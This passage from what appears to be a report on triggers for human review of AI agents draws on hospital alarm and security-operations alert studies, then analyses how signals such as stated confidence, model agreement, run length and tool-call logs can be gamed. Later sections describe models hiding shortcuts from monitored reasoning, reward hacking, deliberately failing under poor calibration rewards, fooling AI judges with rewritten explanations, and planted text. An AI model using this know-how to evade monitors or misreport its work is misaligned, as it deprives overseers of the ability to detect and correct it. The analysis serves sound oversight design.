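Setting alarm limits for each patient is a middle option. Nurses interviewed by Lu and colleagues said they widened the limits for stable patients once they had enough experience to know when this was safe. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) describes a study that adjusted heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% and reported 43% fewer alarms needing no action, with no loss of safety. The study did not assign patients at random, so other changes could have contributed to the result.

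Prompting nurses to adjust the limits had a smaller effect. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) evaluated software that suggests new limits when a nurse keeps silencing the same alarm. In a 56-bed intensive-care unit, heart-rate alarms fell by 9% and breathing alarms by 12%, but oxygen alarms didn't change. Medium- and high-priority alarms together fell by only 3%, from about 155 per bed per day to 151. The study compared two months before the software with two months after, without a control group, and two of its authors worked for the manufacturer.

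Ruppel and colleagues found no deaths or resuscitations linked to alarms in either period. This is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because such events are rare. Finding none among the 659 patients in the second period is compatible with a true rate of about one in 220. The recovery-room trial could detect harm partly because it counted oxygen shortages, which are much more common than deaths. A company that loosens a trigger for human review could count near misses, such as deletions that someone had to reverse, instead of waiting for a lost database.

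## Security operations: measurements and interviews on alert load

Security alerts are closer to process signals than drug warnings are, because many of them come from counting what a computer does. At one research center, about one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack. Many of the others were correct reports of harmless activity. A company can reduce these alerts mainly by giving its detectors more information about its own work. Ranking alerts by how many different signals coincide helps a lot when a team can wait half an hour, but much less when it has to act at once.

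### What a security operations center does

A security operations center (SOC) is a team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Software checks logs against a set of rules and raises an alert when something matches. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) explains that in many centers, junior analysts look at the alerts first and pass whatever they can't settle to more senior analysts, who can block traffic or disable an account.

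Some rules check content, such as whether a file matches known malware. Many others work as process triggers. They fire when one machine contacts 250 others within five seconds, tries many passwords, or looks up more internet addresses in a day than a set limit. Like a retry counter, such a rule doesn't show why the activity is happening, so a company's own security scan sets it off just as an intruder's scan does.

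Analysts also have to work fast. One manager whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed gives the team 30 minutes to contain the most urgent incidents, and the team meets its various time limits 87% of the time.

A security team can receive an alert and still not act on it. In 2013, a malware detector at the US retailer Target flagged an intrusion, and the company's security team in Bangalore reported it to the main team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The attackers stole customers' card data. Kokulu and colleagues say the reason for the inaction is unknown, so the case is not good evidence of alert fatigue, although people often cite it that way.

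### How many alerts come from real attacks

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), matched alerts with incident reports at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. It has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. From December 2020 to July 2022, its network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
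|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Harmless activity with a known explanation | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01% figure is uncertain. One attack produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and two others produced the remaining 13. Without that one attack, the share would have been about one in a million. The unknown alerts may also include attacks that nobody noticed. If one in a thousand of them came from an undetected attack, the true share would be about four times as high. That is still only 0.03%, so the base-rate problem remains under any plausible correction.

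An automatic system blocked the addresses behind some alerts and dealt with 45% of the total, which left about 13,800 a day. At five minutes each, those would take nearly 1,150 hours a day. Nine people can't have examined more than a small fraction of them individually.

All these alerts didn't buy high recall either. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alert. In two of them the attacker used a stolen account to take a small amount of data, in another to send a few phishing emails, and in the fourth to mine cryptocurrency, for which the center had no rule yet. Seven out of 11 is a recall of 64%, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. (The center also had other detectors, which the study didn't cover.)

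The alerts mostly caught what attackers did after they got in. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker entered a database through a username that had no password, and no alert fired. Two minutes later the database server began scanning other machines, and the alerts started. The average machine at the center set off 0.14 alerts in four hours, but this one had set off 1,100 by 7:11, when an analyst noticed and cut it off. A rule that isolated any machine with, say, 50 alerts in an hour would probably have cut it off much sooner.

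The delay fits a wider pattern in the incident reports. More attacks began outside working hours than during working hours, but analysts discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. A company that lets agents run overnight should expect the same delay from any trigger that only adds cases to a queue.

Yang and colleagues warn that the center is unusual. Much of its network is open to outside researchers, so it probably sees more scanning than a company behind a strict firewall would. The study also counted alerts but did not measure how analysts coped with them. The evidence on coping is mostly opinion. In one industry survey, which Yang and colleagues cite from a Forrester report, 51% of 2,303 security staff felt that alert volume overwhelmed their team.

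### Alarms that are true but harmless

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The figure in the title comes from one lead analyst's remark, not a measurement. The analyst said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives but that someone still had to look at them.

In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often report a security event when there isn't one, and two disagreed. One said about one in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Both shares are far higher than the one in Illinois, presumably because these analysts counted only the alerts they had chosen to investigate.

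Like the hospital researchers, the interviewees separated alarms that are wrong from alarms that are accurate but need no action. One rule looked for "drop table", a database command that attackers use, and wrongly fired every time a customer sold a piece of furniture by that name. One interviewee called the accurate but harmless alarms "benign triggers". For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java that the company has decided to keep.

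Neither kind of alert needs human review, so both lower a trigger's precision, but they need different fixes. Fixing a wrong detector takes a better rule, while preventing benign triggers takes information about the organization that a better detector wouldn't supply. In Illinois, about three-quarters of the known harmless alerts came from security tests that the center had arranged with outside firms and from the monitor's reports that its own logging had failed. Someone could have configured the software to account for the tests and send the logging reports elsewhere.

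That information is hard to get because the people who have it often don't pass it on. One analyst described investigating a flood of strange network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had mentioned. The networking team at the next desks didn't know what it was either. In Illinois, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and hadn't documented.

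Many false alarms about agents are likely to be benign triggers. If a storage provider has an outage and an agent retries forty times, the retry count is accurate, but the reviewer has nothing to do. A company could prevent many of these alarms by giving the trigger a list of current outages, planned migrations and newly approved tools.

### Why earlier interviews found less of a problem

Three years before the Oxford study, Kokulu and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue.

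The findings conflict partly because the Oxford survey asked whether false positives were *frequent*, while the earlier interviews were about whether they were a serious problem. All 18 interviewees corrected noisy rules by hand, and one manager said the team was "pretty good" at it. People can get false alarms every day and still regard dealing with them as routine maintenance.

Alahmadi and colleagues' distinction between benign triggers and false positives may explain more of it. If analysts don't count benign triggers as false positives, they can say that false positives are not a major problem even if most of their alerts are unnecessary. This is plausible but hard to confirm. Kokulu and colleagues defined a false positive as legitimate activity that a system labels malicious, which could cover many benign triggers, and it isn't clear whether the interviewees used the same definition.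 Five interviewees complained about being flooded with irrelevant data, but they meant feeds of information on new threats, so Kokulu and colleagues put the complaint under a different heading.

Another difference is that thirteen of Kokulu and colleagues' 18 interviewees defended their own organization's network, whereas five of the seven centers in the Oxford study monitored other companies for a fee. Outside analysts know less about what is normal on a client's network. They also have a reason to pass on doubtful alarms, because a missed attack makes them look incompetent. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are afraid *not* to raise an alarm with the customer.

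Seniority doesn't seem to matter here, since one of the eight analysts and two of the ten managers called false positives a problem. Both studies are small and recruited largely through personal or institutional contacts, so some of the difference between their results could be chance. In any case, a company should count the escalations that led to no action, and record separately whether the trigger was wrong or the activity was harmless, rather than treat reviewers' opinions about false alarms as a measurement.

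### Correct verdicts without reasons

Counting escalations this way depends on reviewers' verdicts. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how good such verdicts are. They gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from the center's records, with the usual tools and about five minutes per case. The analysts had to decide whether each alarm was real and write down why. Two of the six cases were real threats.

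The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. They did best on a scheduled security scan, because the scanner was listed in the company's equipment database. All 12 recognized the scan as harmless, and eight could explain why. On an alarm about developers' network traffic, 11 decided correctly but only one could explain why. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, and one of the weakest came from someone with more than ten years in IT.

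Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts often decide by intuition. They may be right, but their test was strict. They rejected answers that only restated the alert, and they gave analysts only five minutes to investigate a case and write about it. The researchers acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly.

The analysts' 83% should be compared with the 67% they would have scored by calling every alarm false. On the two real threats, they were right in 19 of 24 decisions (79%). This is far better than the coding-agent testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the analysts knew that judging alarms was the whole task. The study also counts an alarm about a Windows connection check as false, but according to a footnote, the machine should never have produced this traffic and the alarm was true. If the footnote is right, the score falls to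 54 of 72, or 75%.

Error rates like these cause trouble for a company that uses verdicts to tune a trigger. By the study's main scoring, and leaving out blank answers, the analysts called five of 46 false alarms real and four of 23 real threats false. Suppose a company's reviewers make errors at the same rates, and a trigger sends them 1,000 cases of which 20 are real. They would mark about 17 of the real cases as real, along with about 107 of the harmless ones. The company would then count 124 of the 1,000 escalations as justified, a precision of 12%, when only 20 of them were (2%). It might conclude that a poor trigger was working fairly well. (The rates come from six cases at one center, so this is only an illustration.)

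A second look at the 124 cases marked as real would remove most of the error, and the tiers of a SOC already provide one. The 876 dismissed cases are harder to deal with, because about three of them would be real problems that nobody would look at again. If the company then adjusted its trigger to ignore cases that reviewers usually dismiss, it would become more likely to miss similar problems.

The missing reasons also matter for tuning the triggers. The developers' traffic was harmless because a firewall rule allowed it. Someone who knows this can exempt exactly that traffic, but someone told only that the alarm "looked normal" might exempt the whole machine. A company should ask reviewers for a reason along with the verdict, and change a trigger only when its records confirm the reason. Asking for reasons would slow reviewers down, so it probably makes sense to do it only for kinds of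 alarm that keep recurring.

### Adding up weak signals

Risk-based alerting is meant to reduce analysts' alert load. The software gives each alert a risk score, adds up the scores for each user or machine, and notifies an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. For instance, a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a large upload may each be too common to investigate. If all three happen on one computer within a day, they may mean that malware has got in and is sending data out.

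The idea dates from 2018 and is popular with users of Splunk, a security product. Some adopters report cutting their alerts by 80% or more. Those are the adopters' own figures, and Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic test. They replaced the threshold with a ranking, so that analysts could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. They then compared several ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets:

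| Ranked by | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| All five measures below, combined | 0.92 |
| Number of *different* kinds of alert nearby, within an hour | 0.87 |
| Number of alerts nearby, within a minute | 0.81 |
| Severity label on the rule | 0.72 |
| Irregular timing | 0.57 |
| Rarity of that kind of alert | 0.48 |

"Nearby" means on the same machine or from the same network address. The researchers chose the weights for the combined score on seven datasets and tested them on the eighth, so the 0.92 doesn't come from fitting the weights to the test data.

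The gains were large on the two datasets where attacks were rarest. Analysts who reviewed the top 10% of alerts would see 43 of the 44 real ones in the first dataset and 50 of the 51 in the second. If the alerts were ranked by severity label instead, they would see about 29 and eight. But reviewing a tenth of the alerts can raise precision at most tenfold, and in the first dataset it would rise from 0.5% to just under 5%. A tenth of the daily alerts left over in Illinois would be about 1,380, or 115 hours of work, so a team that size would have to review a much smaller share.

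A bigger problem for anyone who wants to pause an agent is that the method performs best when it uses alerts from after the one being ranked as well as before it. With a one-hour window, the team has to wait half an hour to rank an alert. When Uetz and colleagues allowed only earlier alerts, the average score fell to 0.75, barely above that of the severity label. They call this drop manageable, which seems optimistic. The score stayed at 0.97 or higher on three datasets but was 0.60 or lower on three others, and a company wouldn't know in advance whether its own data would give a high or low score. The method looks much more promising for choosing which finished runs to review.

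The poor result for rarity weakens the case for triggers on unusual tool use, though the datasets may partly explain it. In one of them, 98% of the alerts came from the attack, so the attack's alerts were the common ones. Even where attacks were rare, the score was 0.99 on one dataset and 0.40 on another. Yang and colleagues had found rarity more promising, since all three attacks they examined involved unusually rare combinations of alerts. But their score sums the rarity of each kind of alert on a machine, so it also rises with the number of kinds, which may be why it worked.

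For agents, these results suggest adding up the signals in a run and giving more weight to different kinds of signal than to repeats of one kind. Forty retries would count as one signal, while retries, an unfamiliar tool and an unusually long run would together count as three. The weakness of any combined trigger is that one harmless cause, such as an outage, can set off several signals at once.

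The company should also keep the events behind each total. The monitor in Illinois merges scanning alerts from the same address into a summary and drops the list of machines scanned. As a result, Yang and colleagues could at first identify the target of only 52% of the alerts. They had to search much larger connection logs, which the center keeps for just two years.

Seven of the eight datasets came from simulated networks, and the eighth combined a real company's activity with a simulated attack. Uetz and colleagues also didn't test whether analysts work better with the ranking. This gap is common, and only a small share of the 87 main studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey had tested an alert-screening method in a working SOC.

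### Exceptions that nobody removes

Tools that rank alerts better leave the noisy rules unchanged. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites earlier work that calls such tools "end of pipe" solutions, and instead examines how to write more specific rules. In practice, teams usually fix a noisy rule by adding an exception, which stops the rule from raising alerts in certain circumstances.

One public rule, for example, detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of the Defender antivirus program delete and re-create such tasks, so in 2022 a maintainer changed the rule to ignore machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. This stopped the false alarms, but the rule now ignores machine accounts even when no upgrade is happening.

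In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced such exceptions through nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many security products use. Maintainers added exceptions in 1,642 changes and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 wider. An estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years.

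Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that nothing prompts people to reconsider an exception, since they usually review a rule because it has fired, and the exception stops it from firing. Exceptions are also easier to add than to remove, because removing one requires knowing what it was for and whether the original cause still exists.

Maintainers didn't seem to give more attention to the exceptions that mattered most. Some rules are the only ones in the collection that cover a particular attack technique, and 63 of 71 exceptions to those rules (89%) were still in place at the end of the study. For techniques covered by more than one rule, 1,093 of 1,268 exceptions (86%) were still in place. The difference could easily be due to chance.

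An old exception may still be needed. If Defender still re-creates its tasks during upgrades, for example, the rule needs some exception for them. The study doesn't count attacks missed because of exceptions, and a public collection of rules may not behave like one company's private rules. Its method of finding exceptions also makes mistakes, and a hand check confirmed about 83% of those it found. These limits don't make it likely that maintainers were regularly reviewing old exceptions.

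A company that supervises agents will build up exceptions in the same way, for instance each time a reviewer approves a new tool for a certain kind of task. It could record the reason for each exception and give it an expiry date. In the Sigma rules, 76% of the removals happened within a year, so people are unlikely to review an exception that lasts longer than that unless they have to. Expiry will bring back some false alarms, which the company could limit by continuing to log the cases an exception silences and having someone check a few before deciding whether to renew it.

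## How easily each signal can be gamed

Here, a signal is gamed when it stops tracking problems because someone or something benefits from fewer reviews. This can happen without anyone intending it. In a mild case, an exception left in place for years reduces the number of reviews without making anything safer. Stated confidence is the easiest signal to game because the agent writes the number itself. A log of tool calls is the hardest to falsify if the company keeps it outside the agent, although harmful work can still leave an ordinary-looking log.

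### Who gains from a quiet signal

Training is the least obvious source of gaming. Suppose a company trains its storage agent with a reward for each folder it handles correctly and a small penalty each time it calls a person. The agent can avoid the penalty by getting better at judging folders, or by reporting 95% confidence where it used to report 70%. Reporting higher confidence is probably easier to learn. The same pressure can arise without a penalty if the company tries five versions of an agent and keeps the one that interrupts people least.

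Outsiders can affect a signal by planting text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a shared file. Planted text can influence anything the agent writes afterwards, including its stated confidence, and can also influence any other model that reads it. The text can change a retry count only by changing what the agent does.

People and companies also loosen triggers to save time, for example by giving coding agents broad allow-rules or letting security exceptions accumulate. This affects every signal, because whoever sets a threshold can raise it. AWS advises customers to make each standing approval revocable, tie it to a specific command or resource, and never approve all future operations of a type. For high-risk operations, it advises either no standing approval or one that somebody has to reconfirm on a schedule. When a user switches on auto mode, Claude Code enforces a similar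 limit by dropping rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, though Anthropic says any list of such rules will be incomplete.

### Stated confidence

Ordinary training can make an agent's confidence higher and more uniform, even if nobody penalizes escalation. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward only for right answers. On AIME problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to about 0.03. Its calibration error from overconfidence grew from 0.31 to 0.36. A trigger that escalates answers with confidence below 0.95 would have escalated an answer of average confidence before the training but not afterwards.

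*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't penalize guessing, so a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the stated confidence is 99% or 20%. The paper proposes subtracting from that reward the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

However, this remedy fails if the penalty is too heavy, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Let a right answer earn 1, and multiply the squared gap by $k$. A model that has a chance $p$ of being right, and says so honestly, earns on average

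$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

With $k=2$ and a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.12. The model could earn about zero instead by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting almost no confidence, and its calibration would look excellent. If $k$ is at most 1, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward, so the model has no reason to fail on purpose. In the experiments, models deliberately failed some questions under badly designed rewards, while the sound designs resisted this.

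Training a model with a sound reward may still not make its confidence informative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such training lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error but didn't improve its AUROC, because the model only shifted between a few values it often used. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that right and wrong answers shared those values, and attributes this to having models write their confidence as text.

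If steady confidence is a normal result of training, a trigger that looks for it will fire on most models trained this way, and the company will be tempted to switch it off. Training a model to vary its confidence wouldn't help, since the numbers could vary without tracking whether its answers are right. A company has to test whether the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on cases that people have checked.

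Ma and colleagues trained a model with separate rewards for the answer and the confidence. It was about as accurate as a model trained only for right answers, and much better calibrated. The method is useful, but it also shows how loosely a model's stated confidence is tied to its work, since a different reward could presumably move the confidence the other way without changing accuracy. Measuring confidence by repeated sampling is somewhat safer, but training can distort that too. Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding only correctness pushes a model toward a single response to each question, which would make repeated answers agree more.

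### Agreement between models

One agent can't produce agreement by itself, so how easily this signal can be gamed depends on how separate the models are. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested this with three copies of the same model, repeating the experiment with three different models. The copies either read each other's answers and then answered again, or each reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Reading each other's answers raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, and the resulting answers were at best about one point more accurate than a simple vote. In longer discussions, the answers of three copies came to provide about as much evidence as the answer of one.

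The copies often changed their answers before giving any reasons. When the researchers interrupted Qwen3.5-9B before it had written any reasoning of its own, 65% of the changes it would make after reading the others were already settled, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. The other two models showed smaller gaps. A model's explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether a good argument persuaded it or it simply copied. The models also gave more weight to a source with a stated track record, so a company should keep unverified track-record claims out of what the panel reads.

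A company can accidentally make a disagreement trigger fire less often by letting its models confer or by buying them all from one supplier. Kim and colleagues estimated that coming from the same company made two models more likely to make the same mistake, by about 7 percentage points on the larger of two leaderboards and about 2 on the smaller. They estimated that sharing an architecture added about 8 more points on the larger one. Separate models are also no longer independent if they all read the same planted text.

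A trigger that fires on unbroken agreement has the opposite weakness. If one model in a panel of five routinely dissents, the panel is never unanimous and the trigger never fires. The company should therefore check how often each model's dissents turn out to be right.

### Run length

A counter outside the agent is hard to falsify, but someone has to decide what restarts it. If any human message does, a user can restart it 45 minutes into a run by typing "ok" without reading anything. Training an agent to keep the count below a limit could then lead it to ask more trivial questions without increasing oversight. Restarting the count only after someone has opened the work is safer, but it will produce more escalations.

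Subagents raise the same problem, because if a limit of 100 steps applies separately to each of five subagents, the job can take 500 steps before anyone reviews it. Claude Code's content check had a similar problem. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the check when the main agent hands over work and again when the results come back, although the second check can only attach a warning. For run length, the equivalent is a single limit on the total number of steps in the whole job.

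With a count like that, an agent can shorten its run only by doing less, which may mean skipping useful reading or testing.

### Logs of tool calls

The software that carries out a tool call can also record it, so the agent can't alter the entry by describing its action differently. It would have to act differently or tamper with the log. Claude Code's default rules block actions that disable logging or change the agent's own permissions. Logs kept this way require storage and engineering time, and they may hold sensitive data that the company has to protect.

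They also cover only what the company controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent from those that cross organizational boundaries. When a system crosses those boundaries, no single organization's controls cover every interaction. A company can log what its purchasing agent sends to a supplier's agent, for example, but not what the supplier's agent does next.

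An accurate log may still contain no sign of trouble. The attacks in Zavrak's tests, for example, mostly kept the usual order of calls. A single call can also run a script that takes many actions. Claude Code's check has instructions to judge what the script would do, but that judgment is a content signal rather than a process signal.

### The signals compared

In the table, E marks a judgment that rests on an experiment and R one that rests on reasoning.

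| Signal | Who produces it | Can the agent change it without changing its work? | What does changing it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The agent (R) | Yes, since training can move confidence while accuracy stays level (E) | Almost nothing (R) |
| Agreement between models | The models and whoever sets up the panel (R) | Not alone, but contact between models increases unanimous errors (E) | Little if the models can confer, much more if they are separate (R) |
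| Run length | A counter outside the agent (R) | Only if the count restarts too easily or leaves out subagents (R) | Otherwise, the agent must do less work (R) |
| Pattern of tool calls | The software that runs the calls (R) | No, if the log is out of its reach (R) | The agent must act differently (R), but harmful calls in the usual order are hard to detect (E) |

Most of the table is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and none of these experiments trained an agent against a step limit or a tool-use detector. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) is perhaps the nearest test. It penalized models during training for settling on an answer early, and the monitor's reading fell to zero both in runs with little cheating and in runs where the models did almost nothing but cheat.

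### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google described a case in which a developer trained on a monitored signal. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without properly doing the task) accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

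Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who tracked only the shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better, when it was behaving somewhat worse. A reviewer who caught every mentioned shortcut would have caught 89% of all shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

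In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less, but it isn't evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which training for reward can produce anyway.

Stated confidence has the same weakness as written reasoning, which isn't one of the four process signals. The agent writes both, and training can change what it writes without changing what it does. This problem applies less directly to a retry counter, because an agent under pressure to keep the count down has to retry less, which changes its work but may not improve it.

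### Keeping the trigger out of training

The usual advice is never to train on a signal used to detect misbehavior. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that doing so teaches a model to defeat the signal, and that the developer can then no longer see the model's behavior where it matters most. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

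The drawback of the rule is that developers can't use some of the best evidence of misbehavior to correct that misbehavior. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that light training against a monitor of written reasoning produced more capable and better-behaved agents. Under stronger pressure, however, models learned to hide their intentions, according to Mowshowitz's account of the same research. A developer who wants the benefit of light training would have to know when to stop, and couldn't use the signal to decide.

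Following the rule doesn't guarantee that the signal stays reliable either. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that on two sets of tasks, a monitor of written reasoning became much less accurate even when training rewarded only task success. Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor made this worse. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar result from a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. The penalty was unrelated to monitoring, but the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described honest work. A company therefore needs to retest its triggers whenever it or its supplier retrains a model.

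### Checks that ignore the agent's explanations

Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the input to Claude Code's automated check, since the agent might, for example, assert in them that the user approved something earlier. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, where text planted by outsiders usually arrives. If a web page contains instructions to send out a password file, the check doesn't need the page's text, because sending the file goes against what the user asked for, whatever prompted it.

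*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting an agent's explanations without changing its actions raised the rate at which AI judges passed failed runs by up to 90%, and that warning the judges helped only partly.

Because the check ignores the results of tool calls, it can't trace where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the check can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against planted text. It also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

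The larger drawback may be that the monitor loses the agent's reasoning. *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only its actions and outputs, but Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made its check worse at catching overeager actions. Both findings are plausible, because a model that plans to cheat on a coding test may state the plan openly, whereas an overeager agent thinks it is helping and writes a justification. Anthropic suggests using both kinds of monitor, because one that sees only actions can catch a harmful action with innocent-looking reasoning, and one that reads the reasoning can catch an innocent-looking action with harmful reasoning. They should run separately so that a persuasive explanation can influence only one of them.

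### Fixed rules and random checks

AWS advises basing the final decision about risk on fixed rules, rather than on a model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent. For example, a planted message can't change the result of a rule that a person must approve any deletion of more than 1,000 files. As a baseline, AWS suggests letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A model may still assess the risk, but its assessment is then checked against the fixed rules. It would make sense to let that assessment add a review but never remove one.

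Fixed rules cause false alarms and need maintenance. The deletion rule flags 1,000 temporary files just as it flags 1,000 payroll records, and fixed rules miss harmful actions that nobody thought to list. Claude Code departs from AWS's advice by letting a model decide on most risky actions, presumably to avoid such interruptions. It withholds tool results from that model, which addresses part of AWS's concern, but the model would still see hostile text that a user pastes into a request.

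Random checks are hard to game because the agent can't affect its chance of selection, as long as the company draws the sample after the run. They also reveal when people have loosened a trigger too far. The reviewer time they require depends on how rare the problems are. They work well for unanimous votes if a few percent are wrong, but serious actions are often much rarer. In the earlier example, with 10,000 actions a day and a trigger that catches nine of ten problems, a reviewer would need about 9,500 random checks to find one missed problem, or 790 hours at five minutes each. If gaming cut the trigger's recall to 20%, finding one would still take about 100 hours. Planted test cases would measure recall faster, but only for the kinds of problem that someone thought to plant.

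### Content checks have the same weakness

Content checks can also be gamed, by people or through training, so one could argue that none of this counts against process signals in particular. Some of the clearest evidence here concerns content. Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts, and the judges in *Gaming the Judge* were reading explanations.

Signals that depend on what an agent writes are easier to game than signals that depend on what it does. This distinction is more useful here than the one between process signals and content checks. Stated confidence is a process signal, but it depends almost entirely on what the agent writes. A rule that triggers review when an agent deletes too many files is a content check, but the agent can avoid triggering it only by deleting fewer files at a time, and a running total for the whole job would catch that too. An outside log of tool calls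 also depends on what the agent does, although it doesn't judge content as the deletion rule does.

Combining a process trigger with a content check helps if the same trick doesn't work on both, because harmful work would then have to look ordinary in the log and also pass as authorized. Anthropic uses the same reasoning to defend against hostile instructions planted in text an agent reads. One model scans that text for such instructions, while the check on the agent's actions never sees it, so an attack has to get past both.
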